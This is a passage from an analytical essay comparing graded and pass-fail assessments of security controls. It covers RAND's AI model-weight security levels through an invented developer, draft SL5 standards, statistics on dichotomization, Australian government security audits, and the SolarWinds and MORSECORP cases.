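RAND borrows only the security measures in these documents, not CMMC's rules for judging them, such as the rule for temporary deficiencies. On a literal reading, a developer that meets 109 of the 110 requirements has not implemented SP 800-171. But the phrase "or equivalent" lets the developer argue that another measure serves the same purpose as the missing one, and RAND doesn't say who decides whether it does.

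### Ten measures at an invented developer

Suppose a developer claims to have reached SL3. It keeps its weights in three data centers, and people and programs access the weights through ten software interfaces. One interface serves customers and returns only text, several support training, and one is an old tool for evaluating models.

An assessor examines ten SL3 measures that directly concern the weights. A full assessment would cover many more, since RAND's overview of SL3 lists 40 measures on top of everything at SL1 and SL2. C2M2 was written for its own practices rather than RAND's measures, so the last column uses only its four possible answers and its rule that an answer of Fully or Largely counts as performed.

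| | SL3 measure | State at the developer | Pass-fail | C2M2 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights are in a few centrally managed locations, and staff cannot make extra copies | Three locations and no other copies | Met | Fully |
| 2 | Machines that hold weights or keys run nothing less secure | Done | Met | Fully |
| 3 | Every path from a public space to the machines has at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints | Done | Met | Fully |
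| 4 | Staff regularly search the premises for unauthorized devices, for example monthly | Done monthly, but the records are slow to search | Met | Largely |
| 5 | Authorized users reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult | The security team has reviewed and certified all ten | Met | Fully |
| 6 | At most 100 people can run their own code with capped output, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies | 60, 12 and 5 people | Met | Fully |
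| 7 | At least two people approve each update to sensitive code, and nobody can bypass this | True for nine interfaces, but one engineer can change the evaluation tool alone | Not met | Partially or Largely |
| 8 | No outside service has access to the weights | Done | Met | Fully |
| 9 | Software detects unusual activity, such as a jump in outgoing data | Done, but the alerts could be easier to sort | Met | Largely |
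| 10 | Staff check samples of the traffic to and from the weights | Done, but their notes could be clearer | Met | Largely |

The pass-fail assessor finds nine measures met and one not met, so the claim to SL3 fails. The decision is easy because RAND counts any code that can access the weights as sensitive, and calls it critical that nobody can get around the second approval, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. There is no second approval for the engineer who maintains the evaluation tool.

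The C2M2 answer is harder to choose because the definitions and the Department of Energy's question about remaining actions conflict here too. The definitions support Partially because the approval rule is incomplete, but the department's question supports Largely because only one action remains.

"Partially" is the better answer because the definition should take priority. Still, a group could choose "Largely" in good faith, which would change the result.

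| Report | Findings | Does the developer perform all ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 9 met, 1 not met | No |
| C2M2, by the definition | 6 Fully, 3 Largely, 1 Partially | No |
| C2M2, read loosely | 6 Fully, 4 Largely | Yes |

HITRUST and ISO/IEC 33020 are more generous, since nine out of ten falls in the top band of both.

### What a reader learns from each report

A reader of the pass-fail report learns that the claim fails and which measure is responsible. But a second developer that let engineers working alone change all ten interfaces would get the same finding, so the reader can't tell that the first developer has most of that measure in place. The report also omits the slow records, the untidy alerts and the unclear notes.

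The C2M2 report with a Partially Implemented answer leads to the same verdict, but it lets a reader tell the two developers apart, because the second developer's answer would be Not Implemented. The three Largely Implemented answers also show the company where it could improve controls that already work.

The report with the grade "Largely" would mislead readers into concluding that the developer performs all ten measures. It would also give the open evaluation tool the same grade as a set of records that is slow to search.

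That gap could expose all the weights. RAND points out that a thief with code that reads a single weight can run it repeatedly until all the weights are out. The engineer could add such code to the evaluation tool without anyone else approving it. The gap in measure 7 also weakens measure 5, because the security team's certification of the tool holds only while nobody changes the code. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and an insider is likely to know which tool the rule leaves out, so covering nine interfaces out of ten gives little protection against this kind of theft.

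None of the three reports identifies the tool unless the assessor adds a note such as "One engineer can change the evaluation tool without a second approval." The assessor could also judge each interface separately, which would give nine answers of Fully and one of Not Implemented and leave little room for disagreement. This is practical for ten interfaces but would be tedious for thousands of laptops.

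### Why a count of measures does not settle the outcome

The score of nine out of ten depends on how the assessor divides the list. In RAND's overview, measures 6, 7 and 8 belong to one entry on protocols for sensitive interactions. If the assessor counts entries instead, the same developer meets seven out of eight.

A count also treats all measures as equally important, which RAND's experts did not. They agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which matter most. For example, SL3 includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when someone opens it. RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. A developer that lacked only honeypots would meet 39 of the 40 measures, and so would one that lacked only the hardened interfaces to the weights, but the second would be in much more danger.

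Even 40 out of 40 would not prove that a system can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders, the outcome RAND defines for SL3. Some of the experts thought the SL3 benchmark should be slightly stricter, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and those who insisted on the low tens would presumably find the limits in measure 6 too loose. The findings also depend on the developer's own list of interfaces. If the developer has forgotten an eleventh interface, an assessor could find every measure met without examining the route a thief would use.

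A developer that lacks one measure may still achieve the outcome, because another measure may cover the same gap. SL3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. If that review includes changes to the evaluation tool, a second person will see the engineer's code, and the developer will have much of the protection that measure 7 is meant to provide.

The developer might also have installed an SL4 measure early: hardware that limits all outgoing data to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5% a year. An engineer who changed the evaluation tool would then need about 20 years to take all the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full size, partly because a compressed copy can still perform well. The theft would then take two years, which still gives the developer time to notice.

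SL3 includes a more direct test of the outcome. An outside team attacks the system with access to the design, the code and an employee's credentials, so it could try to steal the weights through the evaluation tool. If the team succeeded, the developer could hardly claim to stop insiders, however many measures it had implemented. A failed attempt would suggest that the developer can stop insiders, but less conclusively.

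RAND treats these tests as pass-fail. Reviewers test the two independent security layers separately, and if either fails, they judge the whole system to have failed, even if the other layer would have stopped the theft.

### How two documents from 2026 word their requirements

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from AI developers and data center companies, released a preliminary draft of a standard for SL5 in March 2026. The task force wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an "overlay" on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls. For each control, they reproduce NIST's text, fill in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to organizations, and add guidance. Organizations fill in the remaining blanks. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

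Some requirements are easy to judge pass-fail. For example, each network link between two facilities must have at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. An assessor can count the devices and check who made them.

Under the draft, the organization defines which actions need "dual authorization", or approval by two people, "with emphasis on" those involving the protected models or their keys. The invented developer could leave its evaluation tool off the list and claim to have applied the control everywhere it is required. Nine out of ten would become nine out of nine without any change to the system. The omission would be hard to defend, and another control might close the gap anyway, because only tested and signed code may run in the part of the network that holds the weights. But an assessor would have to judge the list as well as the control.

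Other requirements are flexible in different ways. Shielded equipment racks must meet a National Security Agency specification "or equivalent". Developers should use several suppliers for critical components "where feasible" and take other precautions where it isn't. The draft requires a physical cap on data leaving the weight servers but doesn't specify a figure, whereas RAND sets a limit of 50 gigabytes a month for an isolated network at SL5.

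The draft also requires developers to screen incoming data for content meant to corrupt or manipulate their models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so they also require developers to isolate incoming data until it passes screening and to invest in research on better detection. An assessor can check the isolation, but can conclude at most that the screening is as good as current methods allow.

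The draft has no grading scale and no rule for a control that is only partly in place. An assessor could use NIST's pass-fail findings, since the controls come from NIST's catalog. The developer's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the secure facilities comply. The task force lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

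RAND's report on protecting the know-how behind AI models followed in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it estimates what a company would need if it chose to protect a given piece of know-how against a given class of attacker. The report again divides degrees of protection into discrete levels, this time five. At the second level, teams share sensitive research informally with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments, the fourth separates them with encryption, and the fifth isolates them completely.

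Many of the measures include exceptions. At the third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues prohibit USB drives on systems that handle this know-how, except in "tightly controlled and monitored" cases. A company with two USB drives on these systems can therefore meet the measure fully if both are approved exceptions, but not if nobody approved them.

Each level for know-how also includes the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding security level, so under the evaluation tool the invented developer would also miss level 3 for know-how. But a company may choose different targets for its two assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how, which lets it describe uneven protection without grading any single control.

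Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce their benchmarks without a scale for rating measures that are partly in place, but they note that many measures overlap or partly substitute for one another. A company could cite this as a reason to tolerate a gap, but an assessor would still have to decide whether the substitute was good enough.

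## Whether grades give a truer picture of protection

A developer that has secured nine interfaces out of ten is in a different position from one that has secured none, yet a pass-fail assessor records "not met" for both. This is the main reason to expect grades to give a truer picture. The argument has three premises:

- Implementation comes in degrees, so a yes or no leaves out real differences.
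- Assessors can place a control correctly on the scale.
- Weights are harder to steal from a company with higher grades.

All three have to hold. A grade is of little use if assessors get it wrong or if it has no bearing on theft.

### How much a yes or no leaves out

Psychologists and medical researchers often split a measurement into two groups, such as high and low blood pressure, and statisticians have worked out how much information this loses. Suppose that developers' levels of implementation of a control follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An assessor splits the developers at the median, calling the upper half "met" and the lower half "not met".

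Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much the developers differ. If the variance is 1, developers in the upper half are on average √(2/π), or about 0.798, above the overall mean, and those in the lower half are on average the same distance below it. A reader who sees only the finding can do no better than place each developer at its group's average. The gap between the two averages accounts for 0.798², or 2/π, of the variance, about 64%. The other 36% comes from differences between developers with the same finding.

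Dividing observations into more groups keeps more of their variance. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for the normal curve. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, computed how much variance the best possible grouping loses. Subtracting their figures from 1 gives the share of variance kept.

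| Number of groups | Variance lost | Variance kept | Gain from the last group added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 64% | |
| 3 | 19% | 81% | 17 points |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 7 points |
| 5 | 8% | 92% | 4 points |

A single middle grade therefore brings most of the benefit, and going from four grades to five adds little. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a short note for medical researchers, likewise finds that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. C2M2's four answers could keep up to 88% of the variance, but its levels depend only on whether each practice counts as performed. This merges the four answers into two groups, which keep at most 64%.

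These are best cases, because they assume that the cut-offs are in the most informative places. A pass-fail assessor usually puts the cut-off at complete implementation, which may be far from the median. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that a split keeps less of the variance as it moves away from the mean. At one standard deviation above the mean, where about 16% of developers would pass, it keeps only 44%. At one and a half standard deviations, where about 7% would pass, it keeps 27%. The losses are the same when the split is equally far below the mean and most developers pass.

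The loss of information shows up in medicine. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study he wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell on 21,435 randomized trials. About two-thirds of the trials had a yes-or-no outcome. These trials had more participants on average than the others, but their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results were statistically significant. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the comparison is between different trials, but the gap is in the direction the mathematics predicts.

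A customer or a government may still need a yes or no, for instance to decide whether to award a contract. One reader of Erik's post responds that a track coach still times runners in seconds, even though each runner either makes the team or doesn't. An assessor can likewise record that 171 of 200 accounts have multifactor authentication and apply the cut-off afterwards. This is a good argument against recording only a pass or a fail, but it also counts against recording only a grade, because sorting results into four groups loses less information than sorting them into two, but more than recording the number of accounts.

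### When extra grades add little

A pass-fail judgment loses nothing if the thing being judged really has only two states. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) mentions pregnancy as an example. Some security controls are similar. If a thief who breaks into a server finds the encryption key beside the files, it hardly matters how well the company has encrypted them.

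A control can also vary by degrees while its effect changes sharply at one point. Cohen acknowledges that splitting the measurement in two can then match the outcome better than the original measurement, although he recommends keeping the full measurement and modeling the jump. He considers such cases uncommon in the social sciences. They are probably more common in security, where an attacker looks for the one place a control doesn't cover.

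Grades describe coverage well when an attacker makes one blind try, because protection rises in step with coverage. If the attacker makes fifty tries, going from 50% to 90% coverage achieves almost nothing, while going from 99% to 100% raises the chance of stopping every try from 61% to 100%. A scale that separates 50% from 90% would then record a difference that hardly affects protection, and a pass-fail judgment with its cut-off at full coverage would lose much less information. The jump is even sharper with a more selective attacker. The case for grades is stronger for measures that have no such jump, such as the number of people who can copy the weights or the amount of data that can leave the servers in a day.

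Cohen argues that splitting a measure into two categories keeps its original error and adds more. He therefore calls it a misconception that a crude measure justifies a two-way split, a defense researchers sometimes offer. If the error is random, splitting a noisy measurement loses the same fraction of information as splitting a perfect one.

That reasoning assumes that the assessor measures first and then divides the results into pass and fail. In practice, an assessor may reach a grade and a pass-fail finding in different ways, and the grade may be harder to get right. For example, "Does every account have multifactor authentication?" is a clearer question than "Is multifactor authentication largely implemented?"

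Grades can be a fair amount less reliable than pass-fail findings and still keep their advantage. Reliability here means the share of variation in a set of judgments that reflects real differences. On the same bell-curve assumptions, four well-placed grades keep 88% of the variance and a pass-fail split at the median keeps 64%, so the grades come out ahead as long as their reliability is at least 72% of the pass-fail finding's. If the pass-fail findings had a reliability of 0.9, for example, the grades would need about 0.65. This comparison covers only random error. If assessors consistently grade too high, the report can preserve the differences between companies and still overstate how well all of them are protected.

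### Why ordered grades do not average

The grades Not, Partially, Largely and Fully Implemented have an order, but their definitions don't fix the distance between them. The step from Not to Partially might represent a much larger or much smaller gain in security than the step from Largely to Fully. The scale therefore gives readers no basis for adding up the grades, even though a graded report makes it tempting to do so.

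Which developer looks better can depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose two developers each have two controls, and an assessor converts the answers into numbers in two ways, both of which preserve the order of the answers.

| | Answers | Average if the answers score 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average if they score 0, 2, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Fully, Not | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Developer B | Partially, Partially | 1 | 2 |

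Developer A scores higher under the usual numbering, but Developer B does under the other. HITRUST avoids this ambiguity by fixing the points for each rating in advance, and the inspectors who rate US federal agencies do much the same by averaging levels from 1 to 5. This makes the calculation consistent, but it doesn't show that each step up the scale adds the same amount of security.

Some summaries depend only on the order of the grades. An assessor can report how many controls received each grade, or the lowest grade among them. The assessor can also safely rank one developer above another if the first scores at least as high on every control and higher on at least one. Many pairs of developers, including the two in the table, can't be ranked this way, and an average doesn't show that.

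Percentages of coverage are real quantities, so averaging them at least has a clear meaning, although the average still hides the least protected site.

### What happens when auditors check the grades

Two assessors can give the same evidence different grades, as participants in a C2M2 workshop might over the nine interfaces out of ten. A larger problem may be that companies often grade themselves. Australian government agencies also grade their own security, and an independent auditor checks some of the results, which provides a public test of self-grading.

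Since 2013, the Australian government has required many of its agencies to carry out four security strategies, known as the Top Four. These are half of the Essential Eight, which also covers measures such as backups and is published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Agencies graded themselves, and the required grade was "managing", which meant that the agency had implemented all of the Top Four and considered the other four. An agency that fell short could grade itself "ad hoc" or "developing".

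In an audit for 2017–18, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that two of the three agencies it examined had accurately reported their compliance with the Top Four. ANAO also warned that shortcomings in the then-current maturity model for the Essential Eight could lead agencies to overstate their compliance unintentionally.

Later audits covered more agencies. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reports that in 2020–21, five of 18 agencies graded themselves "managing", but only one had appropriate evidence for it. HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed* reports that two of 19 claimed the grade the next year and both could support it, which brings the total to three supported claims out of seven over the two years.

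Seven claims are too few for a reliable error rate, and the improvement from one year to the next could easily be chance. Some of the four unsupported claims may have described controls that worked but were undocumented. The counts also cover only the required grade. An agency that graded itself "developing" had already admitted to falling short, so its grade may have been more accurate.

iTnews' *Fed agencies cop mass fail in core systems cyber review* reports that agencies with inaccurate assessments blamed their interpretation of the requirement's scope and found it hard to tell whether they had met the intention behind each strategy. Most had also assessed a whole system or environment rather than the specific controls for their finance and personnel applications, which the auditors were examining. An AI developer could make the same mistake by grading its corporate network and assuming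 the grade applied to the servers that hold the weights.

The audits give reason to doubt self-assessment, whether it produces grades or pass-fail findings, but these failures don't show that grades are worse. "Managing" was a pass mark on a graded scale, and an agency that wrongly claimed it would probably have claimed to be compliant on a pass-fail form too. One of the three agencies in the 2017–18 audit had misreported its compliance.

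Agencies sometimes gave themselves low grades. According to the iTnews article on core systems, 73% of agencies had reported being below the baseline for the Top Four, which leaves 27% at or above it. InnovationAus' *Govt fails to meet own cyber standards* reports that the ANAO had found 24% of agencies compliant in its performance audits since 2014. The two figures cover different agencies and years, so their closeness may be a coincidence. But they suggest that most agencies were willing to admit falling short, even if some that claimed to meet the requirement did not.

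### Grades that change when the security does not

A grade's meaning can also change. In 2020–21, the ANAO treated "managing" as equivalent to Level Three of the Essential Eight's maturity model. From July 2022, an agency needed Level Two on all eight strategies instead. The Signals Directorate then changed the model in November 2023. TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change* reports that an agency that had not yet carried out the new requirements would have recorded a lower level in 2024 than in 2023, even if its security was no worse. A pass-fail standard can change too, but a company that moves from "met" to "not met" can at least look up the specific requirement.

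More recently, Australia has moved away from maturity grades in reporting on its wider protective security rules. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reports that, under a new "compliance-based" model, 92% of agencies rated as effective overall for 2024–25 and 79% for technology security, which includes cybersecurity. In 2024, according to TechRepublic, only 68% of agencies were at Level Two for restricting Microsoft Office macros, their best result on any of the Essential Eight. The overall rating covers more than cybersecurity, so the 92% and 68% figures may both be accurate. But a reader who compared the new percentages with the old grades could easily mistake a change in reporting for an improvement in security.

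The government has since acknowledged the problem with self-assessment. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* describes a pilot to verify agencies' results for 2024–25, meant to address the "optimism bias" in judging one's own work. New South Wales also planned to check its agencies' grades, starting in 2020–21, but iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reports that the state's auditor found it had not yet checked any. Those grades were modest, with only five of 104 agencies rating themselves at level three or above on a five-point scale for every mandatory requirement, according to FST.

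A 2026 audit shows how much better a self-assessment can be when someone tests the controls. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the Australian National Audit Office found seven of the Essential Eight below the required level at the Department of Parliamentary Services, which runs the Australian parliament's computer network. The department had little evidence for its earlier self-assessments, but it had tested its controls for the latest one. Such testing would make either a grade or a pass-fail finding more trustworthy, and it probably matters more than which one is used.

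### Do higher grades go with fewer incidents?

Even an accurate grade might not predict theft. One way to test this is to compare organizations' answers about their security with what later happened to them. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did something like this in 2023, when it compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of cyber insurance claims.

Its most relevant result here is for multifactor authentication, which made a clear difference only where organizations used it for all remote access, all administrator accounts, and all access to important and sensitive data. Those organizations were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than the others. If 10% of the others suffered one in a given period, about 7% of the organizations with full deployment would.

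This is evidence that implementation matters, but it weakens the case that grades give a truer picture. The visible benefit came at full deployment, where a pass-fail assessor would put the cut-off. If partial deployment brought little benefit, a scale that gave it half marks would have exaggerated the protection. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from partial deployment that the data could not reveal, and it may not apply to controls that improve more gradually.

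Marsh McLennan also has a commercial interest, since it sells insurance and advice on cyber risk. That doesn't make the result wrong, but outsiders can't readily check it against private claims records. The study covered only organizations that sought insurance and answered the questionnaire, and they may differ from those that did neither. They also reported on themselves, so the problem that the Australian auditors found applies here too.

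Any study of this kind also has to establish whether good security came before or after a break-in. A company that suffers a break-in often buys better security, so a survey taken afterwards may find high grades at companies with a history of incidents. Large, well-known companies also tend to spend more on security and attract more attacks. Either pattern could make good security look useless or even harmful. Controls could also look more effective than they are, because a company with good controls is likely to be well run in other ways, and some of the apparent benefit may come from good management.

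Differences in detection create another bias. Suppose two companies each suffer ten intrusions in a year, and the one with better monitoring notices eight while the other notices two. A researcher who counted recorded incidents would conclude that the better-monitored company was four times as easy to break into.

Official records have similar gaps. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* describes Australian agencies that don't report incidents to the Signals Directorate as they should, although many of the unreported incidents may be minor. In one year the directorate notified government organizations 223 times of possible malicious activity its own monitoring had detected. Incident counts based on agencies' own reports would therefore be a weak test of the agencies' grades.

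A good study would also need many companies, because serious incidents are rare and each company either has one or doesn't. If 4% of companies with low grades and 2% of those with high grades suffered a theft in a year, a study would need about 1,140 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reducing the security measure to a yes or no too would make a difference even harder to detect. Cohen found that splitting two related measurements at their means typically reduces statistical power as much as discarding 60% of the cases. His figures assume normally distributed measurements, so they are only a rough guide to break-ins, but they are a reason to keep detailed grades or counts for research, even where the final judgment is pass-fail.

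### From ordinary crime to the theft of weights

Studies based on insurance claims mostly concern ordinary crime, and three differences limit what they can show about attacks on model weights.

Many criminals want money and can try another company if one is difficult to break into, so being somewhat better protected than other companies may be enough to reduce incidents. A state that wants the weights of a particular model can't get them from an easier target, unless another copy exists elsewhere. It has reason to keep trying, and in RAND's highest category, it has several years and $1 billion for one operation. A control that halves the number of break-ins by criminals might only delay such a state.

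Victims usually notice crimes such as ransomware, because their systems stop working or someone demands payment. But a spy who copies model weights leaves the originals in place and has every reason to keep quiet, so the theft may never lead to an insurance claim or appear in any record that a researcher could match to the company's grades.

Very few leaks of leading models' weights are known, and too few companies train such models for a study that needs more than a thousand companies in each group. The closest substitute would be to have skilled teams attack systems with different grades and record how long each attack took. This would test the grades directly, but it couldn't include bribery, threats or years of infiltration.

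Some of the evidence from ordinary crime also applies to attacks by states, but it mainly helps to identify developers that are vulnerable, not those that are safe. If companies with low grades regularly lose data to criminals, a developer with the same grades is almost certainly vulnerable to a state as well. A low rate of theft from companies with high grades, however, shows only that such grades are good enough against criminals.

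## Whether grades blur responsibility for unfinished controls

A grade can describe a control accurately and still leave it unclear whether the company has done what it had to do. The charge that grades blur responsibility has three premises:

- A duty needs a point at which someone has broken it.
- A middle grade lets an organization report progress without reaching that point.
- Readers take "largely implemented" to mean "done".

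The first premise is hard to dispute, because if a contract only asks for "good" access controls, a customer whose data leaks will struggle to show that the supplier broke its promise. But this is an argument only against scales without a cut-off, such as the CSF tiers, and C2M2's scale has a cut-off.

For the second premise, suppose the company with 200 accounts protects 100 this year, 120 next year and 140 the year after. It can report "Partially Implemented" each year and point to some progress. A pass-fail assessor would write NOT MET each year, which is harder to present as good news. But a NOT MET finding doesn't oblige anyone to finish the work unless it comes with a deadline, such as CMMC's 180-day limit.

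The third premise needs evidence about what readers do. It is at least plausible, because C2M2 uses "largely" only for complete practices, while ISO/IEC 33020 also uses it for incomplete ones. A reader who doesn't know which scale the assessor used can't tell from that word whether the work is finished.

Defenders of grades can counter that a pass-fail rule gives organizations other ways to avoid responsibility. Organizations can narrow the scope to exclude the gap, or reword the standard, as AI developers have done with their own security standards. They can also hide a near miss, since admitting to one unprotected account brings the same failing result as admitting to 200.

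Both pass-fail and graded rules can distort what a company works on. Suppose a company has time to protect 30 more accounts. One system has 10 of its 200 accounts unprotected, and another has all 200 unprotected. Under a pass-fail rule, the company gets credit for protecting the last 10 accounts on the first system but none for protecting 20 on the second. Under HITRUST's bands, the first system already gets full points because 95% of its accounts are protected, while protecting 22 accounts on the second would raise it from no credit to 25%. Neither score depends on which system holds the weights.

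### What SolarWinds published and what it recorded

SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and government agencies. In December 2020, it disclosed that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. The attack is widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

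The SolarWinds case is useful here because the company had both a public "Security Statement", written mostly as plain assertions, and private assessments with grades. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) compares the two. Its contents are allegations, and SolarWinds denied misleading anyone. The last column of the table gives the company's replies from its blog post, *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST*, and facts that the SEC accepted in 2025, as reported by the lawyers Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025) in *SolarWinds Dismissed*.

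| Public statement | Internal record, as the SEC alleged | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework "with layered security controls" | In October 2018, staff gave about 300 ratings; more than 25 were 0 and more than 50 were 1, on a scale from 0 to 5 | The framework sets no minimum score, and using it to assess and improve controls is what following it means |
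| Staff get access only on a need-to-know, least-privilege basis | The control on least privilege scored 1 in all three business units in 2018 | The SEC accepted that the company assigned access by role |
| The password policy covers all applicable systems, and the company enforces complex passwords | The company repeatedly failed to enforce strong passwords on all systems | The SEC accepted that the company enforced password complexity |
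| Software development includes penetration testing and other standard checks | A December 2017 presentation recorded no penetration testing of external properties or internal security | The SEC accepted that the company carried out these checks |

The second and third columns can both be largely true, because a company can enforce complex passwords on most systems but not all. The internal grades allowed for such a gap in coverage, but the public claim that the password policy covered "all applicable" systems did not. On this evidence, the grades were more candid than the plain assertions.

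Other parts of the complaint support the argument against grades. In January 2018, managers heard that the company did not follow parts of the section on secure development. The suggested answer was that "improvement" was needed and that teams would begin adopting the process "throughout 2018". According to the SEC, one server connected with Orion was still outside that process in June 2020. This fits the second premise's prediction about how unfinished controls are handled, although nobody in the exchange used a graded scale. The damage came from describing progress without saying which products remained or when the work would end.

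The grades also lost detail as they moved up the company. The 2018 workbook rated individual controls in each of three business units. The 2019 version for senior executives was much less detailed, with a 2.0 for secure software development and a 1.0 for authentication and identity management. SolarWinds later cited its overall score that year, a 3, as strong. An executive who saw only the 3 would have had no reason to ask about authentication.

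Even the lowest grade in the 2017 assessment was ambiguous. A 0 meant either that there was no evidence that the organization met the objectives or that nobody had assessed them. An executive would need to fund a repair in the first case but only an assessment in the second.

### How 6 percent can become 40

In 2019, SolarWinds also compared itself with 325 controls from SP 800-53, NIST's detailed catalog, while considering whether some products could qualify for sale to federal agencies as cloud services. The SEC reported these counts:

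| Finding | Controls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program or practice in place | 21 | 6% |
| May be in place but requires detailed review | 106 | 33% |
| No program or practice in place | 198 | 61% |

The middle row means that nobody had yet checked, although it looks like a partial grade. Some of the 106 controls could have been complete and others absent. If a summary counted the top two rows together, the company would appear to have something in place for 39% of the controls, six times the share it had confirmed.

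Summaries sometimes combine categories in this way. NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures*, a lawyers' account of the original lawsuit, describes a January 2021 assessment in which about 40% of controls were "met or partially met". That phrase doesn't show how many were fully met. The SEC used the figure as a sign of weakness, but a company could use the same figure in its marketing.

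SolarWinds replied that the 2019 review was preliminary, covered a small subset of products that the attack did not affect, and used a different standard from the one the company claimed to follow. The SEC answered that many of the controls applied to the whole organization. The dispute is partly about the review's scope, and that disagreement would also have arisen if the review had counted pass-fail findings.

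### The partly fixed problems

In the clearest example of someone treating partial work as finished, a large technology company asked about SolarWinds' internal security testing in 2019 before completing a purchase. The SEC quoted Brown telling colleagues that he had described the issues "that were partially mitigated as mitigated" and that this should be enough for the sale to go ahead. The testers had rated one of these issues critical, but Brown apparently relied on an employee's opinion that it was a "non-issue".

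This episode fits the counter-charge better than the third premise, even though a partial fix ended up described as a finished one. A seller who has to choose between "mitigated" and "not mitigated" has a strong reason to round up. The internal record distinguished partly fixed problems from fixed ones, but Brown reduced it to a single word, so the customer never saw the middle grade. If he had passed on the grades, the customer could have asked what remained to be fixed.

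The account of this one episode comes from the plaintiff, and no court tested it. A single episode can't show how often grades or pass-fail findings mislead customers.

### What the court decided, and what it did not

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. According to Tannenbaum and Rudawski, he found that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts were "non-actionable corporate puffery", or statements too general for an investor to rely on. He also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. Only the claims about the Security Statement's wording on access controls and passwords went forward.

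His distinction between specific and general statements matters for grades. The surviving statements were specific enough to compare with what the company did, while its general praise for its own security was not and so carried less legal risk. A company that wants to avoid blame may therefore do better with vague language than with a false specific claim, graded or pass-fail. For example, "our security is strong" carries less of this risk than a false claim that "all accounts have multifactor authentication" or that "171 of 200 do".

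No jury decided whether the surviving statements were false. SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial in April 2025. The SEC opposed this in June, and MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025) quotes the SEC's argument that a jury should decide whether to believe a defendant who calls his own incriminating words "hyperbole". Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025) reports that the two sides announced a settlement in principle on July 2, about three weeks before a scheduled hearing.

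The SEC dropped the remaining claims for good on November 20, 2025, without reaching that settlement. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs. Neither the 2024 ruling nor the dismissal is a finding on whether the Security Statement was accurate.

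The lawsuit may also have affected how frankly security staff grade their own work. More than fifty security professionals and organizations, filing as Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations (2024), warned the court that the SEC's claims could discourage internal discussions and self-assessments. They had an interest in the outcome, since Brown was the first security chief the SEC had sued over cybersecurity, but their worry is reasonable. If a low grade can become evidence against the person who wrote it, some people will give higher grades and others will stop recording them. Switching to pass-fail would not solve this problem, because a frank finding of "not met" carries the same risk.

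### A false score that led to a settlement

Defense contractors have to report a numerical score, and a 2025 case shows that a score can be easier to check than a written statement. Even before CMMC, the Department of Defense required contractors to score themselves on the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not implemented, so the lowest possible score is −203.

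MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was really −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who make false claims for payment.

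A score of 104 means the company lost six points, so it failed at most six of the requirements that carry points. A score of −142 means it lost 252 points. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, it failed at least 51.

A yes-or-no report could have hidden the difference between 104 and −142, because neither score is full compliance and a contractor with either could truthfully have answered "no" when asked whether it met every requirement. MORSECORP's score was a much more specific claim, and the consultant's work showed that it was wrong. In this case, the grade exposed the company to more responsibility than an honest "no" would have.

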